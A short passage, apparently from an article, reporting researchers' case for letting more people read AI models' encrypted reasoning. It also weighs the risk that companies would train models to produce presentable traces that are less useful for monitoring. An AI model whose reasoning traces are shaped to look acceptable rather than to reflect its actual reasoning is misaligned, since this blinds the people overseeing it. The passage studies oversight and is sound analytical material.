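Panfilov and colleagues also argue for wider oversight. Only a few people inside each company can now read its models' reasoning. Millions of users would notice different things, and could compare the reasoning with summaries that sometimes misrepresent it. The researchers suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. This would harm a provider less than exposing the reasoning of its current models, because competitors gain less from copying an outdated model. But if public traces embarrassed a company, it would be tempted to train its models to write more presentable ones, which would make the traces less useful for monitoring.

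The argument about customers' data is the strongest of these, and a provider could largely address it without publishing any reasoning. The provider holds the keys, so it could offer a service that decrypts a customer's own blocks, searches them for passwords and personal details, and reports which blocks to delete.
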